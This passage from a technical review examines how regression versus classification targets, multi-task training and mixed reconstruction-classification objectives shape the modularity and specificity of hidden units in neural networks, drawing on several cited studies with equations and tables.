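$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{j,i} W_{ji}^2\, |h_i|^\alpha ,$$

where $W_{ji}$ is the weight from hidden unit $i$ to output $j$ and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. When $\alpha = 0$, activity drops out and only ordinary weight decay remains, which gives no reason to separate the inputs. When $\alpha$ is larger, a unit with strong outgoing weights also has to keep its activity low.

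Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and added this expression to the loss as a penalty, summed over layers, and the networks again became modular. A plain penalty on squared activity also worked but left some units permanently inactive. Separation was clear with a leaky version of ReLU and weaker with sigmoid and tanh units, which level off at high activity. In a linear network that copied its inputs, noise with $\alpha = 2$ produced no separate groups.

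The penalty could also find factors that did not line up with the inputs. When the task began by rotating two of the inputs by 45 degrees, the first layer combined those two as required, and the later layers kept all four resulting factors separate. But the number of training examples needed for separation grew exponentially with the number of factors, because the network has to learn from the data that each output does not depend on any of the other inputs. Qian and colleagues measured connections rather than the information in each unit, and all their targets were continuous.

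## Experiments that change the target: numbers or classes, one task or many

Experiments on networks that predict labels or single quantities can separate the effect of the target's form from that of how much of the input a network must keep. A network that predicts only an object's position can discard the rest of the image, whether the target is a number or one of ten bins. If the hidden layers still differ between the two versions, the cause must be the form of the target or the loss that goes with it.

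Experimenters can also vary how many tasks a network performs on each input. The number and structure of the tasks strongly affect which information the network retains, but discrete targets alone do not make it represent each factor in separate units.

### One function, as a number and as bins

Stewart and colleagues compared squared error on a numerical target with cross-entropy on the same target sorted into bins. They analysed networks with a single input $x$ and one hidden layer of ReLU units. After rescaling, each hidden unit computes a ramp

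$$h(x) = \max(0,\; s(x - c)) ,$$

where $s$ is either 1 or −1. The unit is silent on one side of the point $c$, its kink, and its activity rises steadily on the other side. The network's output is a weighted sum of these ramps.

Many sets of ramps fit the same training examples, so the features depend on which set gradient descent, the usual training method, arrives at. Earlier theory suggests that it favours small output weights. Let $b_j$ be the output weight of unit $j$ in the regression network, or its list of output weights, one per class, in the classifier. Training then approaches the solution of one of these problems:

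$$\text{regression: minimise } \sum_j |b_j| \;\text{ with }\; f(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every example } i,$$

$$\text{classification: minimise } \sum_j \lVert b_j \rVert \;\text{ with }\; v_{y_i}(x_i) - v_l(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every wrong class } l .$$

Here $f$ is the regression network's output and $v_l$ is the classifier's score for class $l$. A sum of ramps is straight except at its kinks, so the regression network needs kinks only where the data bend. The classifier needs them where one class's score must rise above another's.

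Stewart and colleagues proved a version of this for slightly simplified problems. For regression, at least one optimal solution has kinks only at the two ends of the data or at examples where the slope of the target changes. For classification, at least one has kinks only at the ends or at examples whose label differs from a neighbour's.

The absolute-value function on the range from −1 to 1 shows the difference. Its slope changes only at 0, and two units with kinks there reproduce it exactly:

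$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) .$$

Now suppose the experimenter sorts the target into five bins with midpoints 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The label changes where $|x|$ passes 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which happens at eight places along the $x$ axis. The classifier's kinks can lie at the examples on either side of those eight places. There is no reason for a kink at 0, because examples on both sides have the same label. With 50 bins, the label would change at 98 places. The number of kinks therefore depends on how finely the experimenter divides the target, as well as on the function.

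Stewart and colleagues tested the theory in training with a target made of two large triangles and two small ones, using 250 training examples. Under the theory, kinks could occur at only 18 of these examples for regression, but at 230 for classification with 50 bins. They trained each type of network from 30 random starting points.

| | Squared error on the number | Cross-entropy on 50 bins |
|---|---|---|
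| Hidden units | 10,000 | 500 |
| Weights | 30,000 | 26,000 |
| Average validation error (target runs from 0 to 1) | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Best and worst runs | 0.037 and 0.069 | 0.009 and 0.015 |

Even the worst classifier was more accurate than the best regression network. In the worst regression run, the kinks clustered at the peaks of the large triangles, and the network missed the small triangles. The classifier's kinks were spread over the whole range. The researchers suggest that gradient descent has more trouble finding all the kinks when a solution needs only a few.

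A second test used two input dimensions, where each unit switches on along a line instead of at a point, and gave both networks 500 hidden units. The regression network's lines again concentrated in a few places, while the classifier's covered the square more evenly. The unequal widths in the first test are therefore less likely to have caused the difference.

Depth seems to matter more, since regression networks with two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 250 units, fitted the triangles without difficulty. The theory also has gaps. The published proof that squared error favors small weights requires all training inputs to be perpendicular to one another, which is impossible for 250 points on a line. Stewart and colleagues also ignored a scaling factor when they simplified the two problems, and showed the link between sparse kinks and poor training only by experiment.

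### What the kinks mean for specificity

A ramp responds to every input on one side of its kink, so the position of the kink affects how specific the unit is. Suppose a researcher divides the range of $x$ into ten equal bins and computes the selectivity index for units that ramp to the right. The regression unit for $|x|$, with its kink at 0, scores 0.67. A classifier unit with its kink near 0.875 responds only in the last bin and scores 1, but one with its kink near −0.875 responds almost everywhere and scores 0.39.

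Binning the target therefore makes the units vary more in specificity, with some very specific and others less specific than those of the regression network. No hidden unit needs to respond to only one bin, because the network can build a narrow class score by combining several broad ramps.

The one-dimensional experiments cannot test modularity because their data have only one factor, which makes every active unit modular by definition. In the two-dimensional test, a unit whose line runs parallel to an axis would encode one coordinate, and a unit with any other line would mix the two. Stewart and colleagues examined how the lines were spread but not whether they were parallel to the axes.

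### Position or category from the same images

In *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the comparison in deep networks with realistic images. They used a 3D graphics engine to produce up to 100 million images, each showing one object at a random position and angle against a random background. The objects were drawn from 548 individual models in 117 categories. They trained convolutional networks with the same architecture on the same images, some to predict distance, position or rotation with a squared-error loss, and others to predict the category or the individual object with a cross-entropy loss.

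The researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar two networks' layers were on 2,000 images not used in training. In the early and middle layers, a network trained on a spatial quantity was often as similar to one trained on categories as two category-trained networks with different random starting weights were to each other. Clear differences appeared only in the last few layers and were largest for networks trained on rotation.

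Part of the explanation is that the networks kept information their targets did not require. Xie and colleagues trained networks on a spatial quantity, using either the full image set or images with little variation in category. Category was easier to decode from the intermediate layers of the networks trained on the full set, although none of these networks had received category labels. Similarly, in networks trained on category, more variation in position made position easier to decode from the intermediate layers, but harder to decode from the last two. A comparison between a classifier and a regression network can therefore give different results depending on the layer.

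This experiment keeps the images and architecture fixed but changes more than the form of the target. One network has to predict category regardless of position, and the other position regardless of category, so their layers near the output could differ even if both targets were numbers. The output sizes also differed, with one output for distance and 117 for category.

CKA also cannot tell whether single units are modular. To compute it, a researcher puts the activity of each layer in a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtracts each unit's average. If the two matrices are $X$ and $Y$, then

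$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^{\top},\, YY^{\top} \rangle}{\lVert XX^{\top} \rVert \; \lVert YY^{\top} \rVert} ,$$

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. Rotating a layer with a matrix $R$ leaves $XX^{\top}$ unchanged, because $XR(XR)^{\top} = XX^{\top}$. The graded code for two factors, with units $A$ and $B$, and the rotated code, with units $A+B$ and $A-B$, therefore have a CKA of 1, although one is fully modular and the other fully mixed. The graded and one-hot codes have a CKA of only 0.58, although both are fully modular. Xie and colleagues' results show that networks trained on numbers and on categories arrange the images similarly until late in the network. Their units could still differ.

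### Numbers written as text

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about the map positions of 5,075 real cities. Each city had a random identification number, so a model could learn where the cities were only from the answers to the questions. Seven tasks used the same map:

| Task | Answer |
|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | Whole number |
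| Area of a triangle of cities | Whole number |
| Angle formed by three cities | Whole number of degrees |
| Perimeter of a shape | Whole number |
| Compass direction from one city to another | One of eight directions |
| Whether a city lies inside a shape | True or false |
| Whether two line segments cross | True or false |

Every target in the table was discrete, even the numbers, so the experiment varied the question but not the form of the target. The models processed text one character at a time and were trained to predict the next character, so the answer 769 consisted of the characters 7, 6 and 9. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for such training, giving the correct first digit a probability of 0.1 incurs the same loss as giving the correct last digit a probability of 0.1, although a wrong first digit could put the answer off by hundreds.

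The models' internal arrangement of the cities depended on the training task. Training on distance produced threads, angle a two-dimensional sheet, compass direction separate fragments, and the inside task a diffuse cloud. These differences did not follow the division between numerical and categorical answers. Distance and angle both have numerical answers, yet distance gave the representation least like the others. For six of the seven tasks, a linear decoder could still recover the cities' coordinates accurately. The exception was the crossing task, which the models failed to learn when trained on it alone.

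Models trained on two tasks each had much more similar representations than models trained on one task each, even when the two pairs had no task in common. In the upper layers, the average CKA reached about 0.85 with two tasks and rose little with a third. The models also learned the crossing task when trained on any other task alongside it. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the world map appeared in the directions of greatest variance, so no trained decoder was needed to find it.

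Later training did not always use the shared map. When Park added 100 invented cities and trained the seven-task model further on pairs of tasks, a decoder fitted to the original cities located the new ones well unless one of the tasks was distance, in which case the errors were nearly ten times as large. Park suggests that training on distance stored the new cities in other directions of the layer. The study measured directions and similarity between whole layers, so it does not show how the map is distributed across individual units.

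### How yes-or-no answers reveal coordinates

Training a network on many classification tasks can force it to retain continuous quantities. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves this for a network that receives noisy observations of a hidden point and has to report which side of each of several boundaries the point is on. Each task is a yes-or-no question about one boundary, which in two dimensions is a straight line. The observations reach the network only through a fixed nonlinear transformation, much as a camera turns an object's position into pixels.

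The proof relies on the network's uncertainty. After $t$ observations with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate of the point is some position $\mu$ with a remaining uncertainty of $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$. If boundary $i$ has direction $c_i$ (a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the line) and offset $b_i$, the probability that the answer is yes is

$$p_i = \Phi\!\left( \frac{c_i \cdot \mu - b_i}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}} \right) ,$$

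where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. A network that reports this probability correctly has also measured the distance from the boundary, because the formula can be inverted:

$$c_i \cdot \mu = b_i + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}\, \Phi^{-1}(p_i) .$$

Suppose the two tasks are to decide whether the first and second coordinates are above zero, and the remaining uncertainty in each coordinate is a standard deviation of 0.1. If the correct probabilities are 0.84 and 0.98, the estimate $\mu$ lies about one standard deviation above the first boundary and two above the second, so its coordinates are about 0.1 and 0.2. In general, each task gives one linear equation for $\mu$. If there are at least as many tasks as dimensions and the boundaries point in enough different directions, the equations determine every coordinate.

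The same argument explains why the units encode the coordinates almost linearly. In Vafidis and colleagues' networks, the readout applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function very similar to $\Phi$, to a weighted sum of the units, so this sum must be nearly proportional to the distance from the boundary.

Without noise, the argument fails. Every correct probability is then 0 or 1, whether the point lies just beyond the boundary or far from it, so the answers contain no information about distance. The same distinction separated linear recovery of factors from neural collapse, where every training image belonged to one class with certainty. In the experiments, a network trained without input noise did not develop the same continuous map. More noise during training improved the map, even though it made the task harder. With stronger noise, three tasks worked about as well as twelve.

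They tested the theory mainly in recurrent networks with 64 units, trained with cross-entropy on points in a square. To check that the code for the coordinates was the same everywhere, they fitted a linear decoder on three quarters of the square and tested it on the remaining quarter. The median $R^2$ was 0.96, against 0.97 for a decoder fitted on the whole square. With more dimensions, decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than dimensions and improved once there were at least as many. Decoding from transformers was almost perfect with as many tasks as dimensions, while recurrent networks sometimes needed more tasks.

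Single units still responded to both coordinates in both the recurrent networks and the transformers. The recurrent networks' units could not have negative activations, and only about 10% of them were active at a time, so the code was sparse as well as mixed. Vafidis and colleagues call a representation disentangled if the directions that encode different factors are perpendicular. The rotated code is disentangled by that definition, although its modularity is 0.

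The tasks may help explain the mixing. Their boundaries ran at many angles, so no task singled out the two coordinates the researchers chose to describe the square. The theory of non-negative units could still predict separate units for the coordinates, because points that fill a square include all four corners, but the theory also requires penalties on activity and weights.

A network trained on one yes-or-no task needs to keep at most one bit of information about its input, but a network trained on enough different tasks under uncertainty must estimate every relevant coordinate. Adding tasks therefore brings the information a classifier must keep closer to what an autoencoder must keep, even though every target is still discrete.

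### When the rule depends on the context

Other tasks favor dividing the network's units into groups. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, give the example of choosing fruit to eat either today or later in the week. The correct answer for the same banana differs between these two contexts.

Their networks received three binary variables that mattered for the decision, four that did not, and a signal showing which of two contexts applied. In each context, a task divided the inputs into two categories with a randomly chosen linear boundary. Each network had 200 ReLU units in one hidden layer and learned between one and twenty such tasks at once.

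The experimenters also varied how the input presented these variables. At one extreme, each variable had its own direction in the input, which made the input low-dimensional. At the other, each combination of values had its own direction, much like a one-hot code for every possible stimulus. In between, the inputs were weighted sums of these two forms. The outputs were always yes-or-no answers.

Johnston and Fusi counted a unit as specialised if its average activity was below 0.01 in one context but not in the other. To detect subspace modularity, they measured how much the directions of activity in the two contexts overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with the overlap when they split the inputs by some other variable:

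$$\text{subspace specialisation} = \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\text{average overlap for other variables}}{\text{average overlap for contexts}}\right) .$$

If the overlap is 0.1 between contexts and 0.4 for the other splits, the score is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If context divides the activity no more than other variables do, the score is 0. A value above 0.05 on either measure counted as a sign of modular structure.

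| Input | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable has its own direction | Separate groups of units for the contexts | Separate groups of units for the contexts |
| Each combination has its own direction | No special structure for context | Separate subspaces, but no separate groups of units |

Whether separate groups of units formed depended on the dimensionality of the input and hardly at all on the number of tasks. A revised version of the paper, Johnston and Fusi's *When and why modular representations emerge*, extends the claim from context-dependent tasks to complex behaviour in general, and also reports that separate groups form only with low-dimensional inputs.

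### Why the input decides

Take one decision variable, $v$, and one context signal, $c$, each equal to −1 or 1. The correct answer is $v$ in the first context ($c = 1$) and $-v$ in the second. No weighted sum of $v$ and $c$ can give all four answers, so the hidden layer has to transform the input. Four ReLU units are enough:

$$h_1 = \max(0, c+v), \quad h_2 = \max(0, c-v), \quad h_3 = \max(0, -c+v), \quad h_4 = \max(0, -c-v) .$$

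Units $h_1$ and $h_2$ are active only in the first context, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ only in the second. The readout $h_1 - h_2 - h_3 + h_4$ always has the correct sign. Because the units for one context are inactive in the other, the readout can use different weights in each context without interference.

If the input has a separate direction for every combination, a linear readout could solve the task without the hidden layer, so the task does not require the network to divide its units.

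Context is not always the only way to split a problem into linear parts. For a single task, dividing the inputs by one of the decision variables may work just as well. Johnston and Fusi calculated how many such alternatives survive as tasks accumulate, assuming for simplicity that each task uses a single decision variable in each context. With $D$ decision variables and $P$ tasks, the expected number is

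$$D\left[1 - \left(\frac{D-1}{D}\right)^{2} + \frac{D-1}{2D^2}\right]^{P} .$$

For three variables, the bracket equals 2/3, and the average number of alternatives falls from two with one task to about 0.05 with ten. Splitting by context works for any number of tasks. As expected from this, subspace specialisation in networks with low-dimensional inputs grew with the number of tasks, and grew faster with more decision variables.

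For inputs between the two extremes, whether separate groups of units formed depended on which part of the input supported faster learning. The researchers compared the parts by training some networks on the low-dimensional part alone and others on the part with a direction for each combination. The separate groups began to disappear at about the mixture where the second part became faster to learn from. Removing the irrelevant variables left fewer combinations to learn, so the groups began to disappear in mixtures with less of the second part. Larger starting weights also shifted this point, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

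### Separate groups are not modular units

The four units in the example divide into two groups, but none is modular if context and the decision variable both count as factors. Each unit fires in one of the four conditions and carries 0.31 bits about $v$ and 0.31 bits about $c$, so its modularity is 0, although its selectivity for context is 1. The units show nonlinear mixed selectivity, which the task requires because the correct answer depends on the combination of the two factors.

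"Modular" therefore means something different in Johnston and Fusi's experiments than it does for disentangled autoencoders. In the experiments, modules are groups of units that are active in different contexts. The count of specialised units depends on whether each unit is silent in one context, not on how many decision variables it encodes in the other. From that count alone, a researcher might conclude that classification gives each factor its own unit, but units in the example combine two factors completely.

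Networks with separate groups or subspaces also learned a new context faster when its rules matched those of a familiar context, while networks without such structure learned faster when the new rules were unrelated. A network's success on its original labels does not show whether it has this structure.

### Adding pressure through the readout

Vafidis and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Lachapelle and others that training on many tasks separates the factors if each task depends on only a few of them and the readouts are trained with a sparsity penalty.

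Suppose two uncorrelated factors, $f_1$ and $f_2$, have equal variance. One layer has $f_1$ and $f_2$ as its units, and another has the rotated units $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which have the same variance. The sparsity penalty, as in the lasso, is the sum of the absolute readout weights over two tasks.

| Quantities the tasks need | Penalty with separate units | Penalty with rotated units |
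|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 2 | 2.83 |
| $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 2.83 | 2 |

The sparsity penalty on absolute weights favours modular units when each task depends on one factor, and mixed units when each task combines both. A penalty on squared weights would be 2 for either layer with either kind of task, so it would favour neither. If the tasks use many boundaries at evenly spread angles, as in the experiments on recovering coordinates, the absolute weights sum to about 1.27 per task on average for either layer, so the sparsity penalty also favours neither.

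The calculation is the same whether the readout produces a number or the score for a yes-or-no answer. The penalty acts on the weights that lead to the output, so the result depends on which factors each task needs. The calculation assumes that the network cannot reduce a unit's readout weights by increasing its activity, which is why the units in the example have a fixed variance.

Constraining unit activity can also produce groups of units in networks that learn many tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, when unit activity had to be positive, clusters of units carried out reusable parts of the tasks.

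### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Discrete targets are not sufficient to produce modular units. The recurrent networks that recovered coordinates had only yes-or-no targets, but their units responded to both coordinates. In the context experiments, the units stopped forming separate groups when the input changed, even though the targets stayed discrete.

A discrete target is not necessary for modularity either. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks with numerical targets to output a pixel's region and its position within that region, and the units separated the two factors under the right constraints.

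The effect on specificity is less clear. Binning a target can shift the points at which units begin to respond, at least in shallow networks, so that some units respond to a narrower range of inputs and others to a broader one. A stronger test would train deep networks on images with several known factors, use the same quantities as targets once as numbers and once as bins, and score the units separately for modularity and selectivity. The binning study used one or two inputs and did not score units, and the image study compared whole layers, so neither provides that test.

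## Experiments that combine reconstruction and classification in one network

An experimenter can attach a decoder and a classifier to the same encoder and change only how much each contributes to training. The images and the encoder's architecture stay the same, so a change in the shared units must come from the objective. But adding a classifier adds both a loss and a set of labels, and most of these experiments can't fully separate their effects.

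*The geometry of efficient codes* (D’Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo, 2025) reports the experiment that reveals most about single units. It uses 200,000 generated black-and-white images of 13 by 13 pixels. A horizontal line divides each image, with one noisy vertical line, or "corridor", above it and another below. Each corridor can be in any of 13 positions, independently of the other, so the data have two known factors.

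### Two positions and five units

The network was a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable penalty on the latent distribution. It had five latent units, three more than the factors require. In its general form, training minimised

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \gamma\,\lvert D_{\text{KL}} - C \rvert + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{cls}}^{(i)} .$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the VAE's penalty on the latent distribution. Its average is an upper limit on the information that the layer carries about the image. A large $\gamma$ keeps $D_{\text{KL}}$ close to the capacity $C$, which the researchers raised during training to a final value of 0.3, 1, 3, 6 or 10 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The last term adds the losses of $n$ classifiers, so $n = 0$ gives pure reconstruction.

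If all combinations are equally common, specifying both positions exactly takes $2 \log_2 13 \approx 7.4$ bits. The highest capacity, 14.4 bits, is more than enough for this, but the lowest, 0.43 bits, is too little to reliably specify which half of the picture even one corridor is in.

With reconstruction alone and 10 nats, only two units were active. Each varied smoothly with the position of one corridor from left to right and did not respond to the other, so the code was modular, compact and graded. This separation arose without labels, and the units could take negative values.

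The linear calculation for VAEs does not explain this choice of axes, because the two corridors affect the pixels about equally, which makes all rotations of the axes equally good under the calculation. Something the calculation leaves out must have determined the axes, perhaps the nonlinear way pixels change as a corridor slides across the picture.

### Lower capacity, fewer levels

At 0.3 nats, reconstruction alone still used one unit per corridor, but each unit now had roughly two levels of average activity, one for the left and one for the right. The images clustered around four typical cases, with each corridor near position 2 or position 10. D'Amato and colleagues call this prototypization, meaning that the network represents similar images as if they were the same typical image.

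So units can become more categorical even when the training includes no categories. How much more specific they become depends on how positions are binned. With the baseline removed, a unit that rises in equal steps over 13 positions has a selectivity index of 0.37 for single positions, and a two-level unit that is active for six of the 13 scores only slightly higher, at 0.41. If positions are divided into left and right halves instead, the graded unit scores 0.52 and a unit that switches exactly at the boundary scores 1. The low-capacity units were specific to half of the range rather than to any one position.

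The units were also less reliable than a switch. A noiseless two-level unit would carry about 1 bit, but the capacity limited the whole layer to 0.43 bits. The heat maps used as evidence don't show this noise because they plot each unit's average activity for each of the 169 combinations of positions.

The frequency of the images also had an effect. In one dataset, pictures with the lower corridor on the left (positions 0 to 6) were ten times as common as the others. At 0.3 nats, one unit followed the upper corridor, and another distinguished positions of the lower corridor only within the common half. For every position in the rare half, the second unit behaved like an inactive unit, and the network drew the lower corridor at position 3. Ignoring the rare images added little to the average error. D'Amato and colleagues call this specialization, meaning that the network devotes more of its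 capacity to some inputs and less to others. Here it also made one unit more specific, again without labels.

Unequal frequencies could also disturb modularity. With the same bias at 10 nats, four units were active. Two each gave the rough position of one corridor, and the other two added finer detail. When pictures with aligned corridors were ten times as common as the rest, the network again needed more than two units, and the aligned pictures moved further apart in the latent space. Every combination of positions still occurred in both datasets, so the factors remained range independent. This does not contradict the theorem about range independence, because that theorem covers non-negative linear units and a different penalty.

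### What labels did to the units

D'Amato and colleagues then trained five more networks to reconstruct and classify the balanced images simultaneously. The numbers of bits in the table are calculated as if all 169 combinations were equally common.

| Added label | Bits in the label | Units at 10 nats | Units at 0.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Two active, one graded unit per corridor | Two active, one nearly binary unit per corridor |
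| Order: is the upper corridor left of the lower one, or level with it? (E2M1) | 1.00 | Two main axes, rotated by 45 degrees | One active, for the label |
| Corner: any picture except those with the upper corridor at 6 or more and the lower below 6 (E2M2) | 0.81 | Similar to order | Similar to order |
| Alignment: are the corridors in the same position? (E2M3) | 0.39 | Four active, one for alignment and three for positions | One active, for alignment |
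| Bins: which of 25 combinations of position ranges? (E2M4) | 4.59 | Five active, some for one corridor and some for both | Only 9 of the 25 classes represented |
| All four labels (E2M5) | More than 4.59 | A mixture of the patterns above | Only order and corner solved |

The order label depends only on the difference between the two positions. At 10 nats, one latent unit represented this difference and the other represented the sum, which is the rotated code from the comparison of metrics. Adding a classifier therefore reduced the layer's modularity from full to almost none, if the two positions are taken as the factors. The difference unit was enough to solve the task, and the sum unit improved the reconstruction.

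Cross-entropy alone would not have required this rotation, because the linear classifier could have computed the difference from the two original units. The VAE's noise probably explains it. Suppose, as in the earlier linear example, that both positions have a sensitivity of $d^2 = 5$, and that the classifier increases the loss from errors in the difference, raising the difference's sensitivity to 15 and leaving the sum's at 5. Units for the difference and the sum then add $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 16 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 6 \approx 3.29$ bits to the loss. Units for the separate positions each have a sensitivity of 10 and together add 3.46 bits, so the rotated code has a lower loss.

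The rotation reflects what the label depends on, so the same reasoning would apply to a network that had to output the difference as a number. D'Amato and colleagues did not train such a network, so it's unclear whether it matters that the label is categorical.

The label also changed the distances between images. For every pair, the researchers divided the distance in the new latent space by the distance in the reconstruction-only one. On average, images in the same class had moved closer together and images in different classes further apart. At 0.3 nats, the effect was much stronger. Only one unit remained active, and the images formed two clusters, one per class. The researchers call this separation of classes orthogonalization, after a similar finding in the visual cortex of rodents. The term does not mean that each factor has its own unit.

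### When a class gets its own unit

Unlike the label in the order task, the alignment label produced a class-specific unit. At 10 nats, this unit was nearly binary and active only for pictures with aligned corridors, while three other units encoded the positions.

The difference arises because a linear classifier cannot compute alignment from graded position units. If three pictures have corridor positions (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), only the middle one is aligned. Its coordinates are the average of the other two, so any linear score for it is the average of their scores and cannot be higher than both. The classifier therefore needs something new in the layer, and a unit for alignment provides it. A nonlinear classifier could compute alignment from the two positions and might have left the units as they were, so the specific unit came from the label together with the linear classifier.

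This unit also shows that a unit can be specific without being modular. An ideal version, active only for aligned pictures, is perfectly selective for the alignment label but completely mixes the two corridor positions. It fires for one picture in 13 whatever the position of the upper corridor. Like the earlier unit that fires when $A + B$ is odd, it carries no information about either factor alone, but once one position is known, it carries 0.39 bits about the other.

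The task with 25 classes comes closest to comparing a continuous quantity with a binned version of it. Each corridor's position fell into one of five ranges, and the label gave the combination. Reconstruction alone had produced smooth gradients, but adding classification made several units more categorical, with sharp bands that followed these ranges. Some bands depended on one corridor and others on both. Two units, one for each corridor, would have been enough to encode the label, but the network used all five units, and some of them combined both corridors. Because the label was a single 25-way class, the experiment can't show whether two separate five-way labels would have kept the corridors in separate units.

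With all four labels, the units at 10 nats combined the patterns from the single tasks. At 0.3 nats the network solved only the order and corner tasks, and its images formed three clusters. These two yes-or-no labels have only three possible combinations, because a picture with the upper corridor at 6 or more and the lower one below 6 always has the upper corridor further right.

### Reconstruction got worse, and capacity matters to the comparison

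At every capacity, the networks with classifiers reconstructed the images less accurately than the one without, and the network with all four classifiers was the least accurate. More capacity improved reconstruction in every network.

D'Amato and colleagues also suggest that harder classification tasks lead to more detailed representations. The order and alignment networks reached an F1 score of 0.8 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) with 0.3 nats of capacity, and had a reconstruction loss of 0.15. The 25-class network needed 10 nats to reach the same score, and its reconstruction loss was 0.06. But these networks have very different capacities, and reconstruction improves with capacity even without a task, so the figures mostly reflect how many bits each label needs.

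Across these experiments, capacity explains the two-level units, labels explain the rotation and the alignment unit, and both contribute to the two-cluster layers. The researchers judged modularity and specificity from the heat maps without computing a score for either, and they trained each model once at each capacity. The 45-degree rotation is visible by eye, but a second run could have produced a different number of active units in the more complicated cases. The researchers expect the results to extend to data with more factors but have not tested this.

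### What each objective costs the other

Rathjens and Wiskott measured the conflict on a much larger scale, training about 10,000 networks on their weighted sum of the two losses with twelve values of $\lambda$ from 0 (classification only) to 1 (reconstruction only). The encoders were fully connected, convolutional or vision transformers, and the images were handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They were motivated by the common belief that classification and reconstruction help each other in deep predictive coding networks, which do both through shared layers.

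They found no such benefit. Accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 0$ and reconstruction was best at $\lambda = 1$. As $\lambda$ increased, accuracy fell and reconstruction improved almost steadily, although reconstruction error changed less regularly for fully connected networks on MNIST. Accuracy fell sharply only when $\lambda$ was close to 1, while reconstruction got worse more evenly as $\lambda$ decreased. Both were reasonably good at about $\lambda = 0.9$.

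| Weight on reconstruction | Classification | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | Best | Worst; images resemble a typical member of the class |
| $\lambda = 0.2$ | Slightly below the best | Some individual detail |
| $\lambda = 0.9$ | Still good | Good |
| $\lambda = 1$ | Worst, with a sharp drop for transformers | Best |

The value 0.9 has no special meaning, because the two losses have different scales. In *Antagonism between Classification and Reconstruction Processes in Deep Predictive Coding Networks*, a shorter account of the same experiments, Rathjens and Wiskott plot mean squared errors of roughly 0.01 to 0.1. The cross-entropy for guessing evenly among ten classes is 2.3, so even at $\lambda = 0.99$ such guessing would add 0.023 to the total loss, about half as much as a squared error of 0.05. A network with 99% of the nominal weight on reconstruction can therefore still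 lower its total loss substantially by learning to classify.

Wider bottlenecks reduced the conflict between the two objectives. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the fully connected networks trained only to classify were already close to their highest accuracy with four latent units, while reconstruction kept improving as the researchers added units, up to 512. In wide layers, every mixture with some weight on classification came close to the accuracy of the pure classifier. Larger networks also reduced the conflict. On MNIST, the accuracy of the smallest fully connected network fell substantially from about $\lambda = 0.6$, while the largest lost a little near $\lambda = 1$.

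This is good evidence that the two objectives compete for limited space, as the difference in the number of bits they need would suggest. Space isn't the full explanation, though, because training only for reconstruction gave lower classification accuracy even in wide layers, where a very small weight on classification closed most of the gap. As with Balestriero and LeCun's paired autoencoders, having enough room to encode the class did not ensure that a classifier could easily read it.

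Hiding parts of the image gave a similar result. When the vision transformers had to reconstruct images from a third of their patches, the latent layer became more useful for classification. Training them to reconstruct only the hidden patches helped more than training them to reconstruct the whole image. But masking made full reconstructions worse, and a network without masking at $\lambda = 0.99$ had both better reconstructions and a latent layer more useful for classification.

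### The same classes as stars, clouds and clusters

Rathjens and Wiskott also plotted the activity of networks with only three latent units. At $\lambda = 0$, each of the ten classes formed a nearly straight line from a common centre, and the lines pointed in directions as different as possible, like a star. At $\lambda = 1$, the classes formed overlapping clouds. A mixture of $\lambda = 0.2$ kept the star but scattered the points around its lines.

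The star separates the classes well, but three latent units cannot give each of the ten classes its own unit. The latent units ended in a ReLU, so their activity was never negative. A class that activates only one unit must lie along one of the three axes, and one more class could leave all three units inactive. At least six classes must therefore activate two or more units, however well the classifier works.

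*SEMASIA* compares a classifier and an autoencoder without mixing their losses. Both networks had the same kind of encoder, with four convolutional layers, followed by two fully connected layers in the classifier and a mirrored decoder in the autoencoder. The researchers tracked both networks through training by reducing each layer to a single dimension with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and colouring the points by class.

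Clusters appeared gradually in the classifier's encoder, and related classes also came together, although the labels did not indicate which classes were related. Animals separated from vehicles on CIFAR-10, and footwear separated from clothing on Fashion-MNIST. The classifier's final layers only rearranged these clusters, so the end of the encoder is a sensible place to compare the two networks, at least for class structure.

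The autoencoder's weaker clusters are harder to interpret because the plots were coloured only by class. A layer that arranged images by brightness or position would look disorganised in such a plot. The comparison therefore measures class separation, not modularity or specificity.

### Single units in networks that recognise, compress or do both

Christensen and Zylberberg (2020) measured single units in an older study, *Models of primate ventral stream that categorize and visualize images*. They wanted to know which objective best explains activity in the ventral stream, the series of visual areas in the primate brain that supports object recognition. They placed pictures of clothing at random positions and angles on natural backgrounds, and trained versions of one architecture to name the item, reconstruct the image, or do both. The encoder ended in 500 linear units, and all three versions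 used the same normalisation, so normalisation cannot explain differences in selectivity between them.

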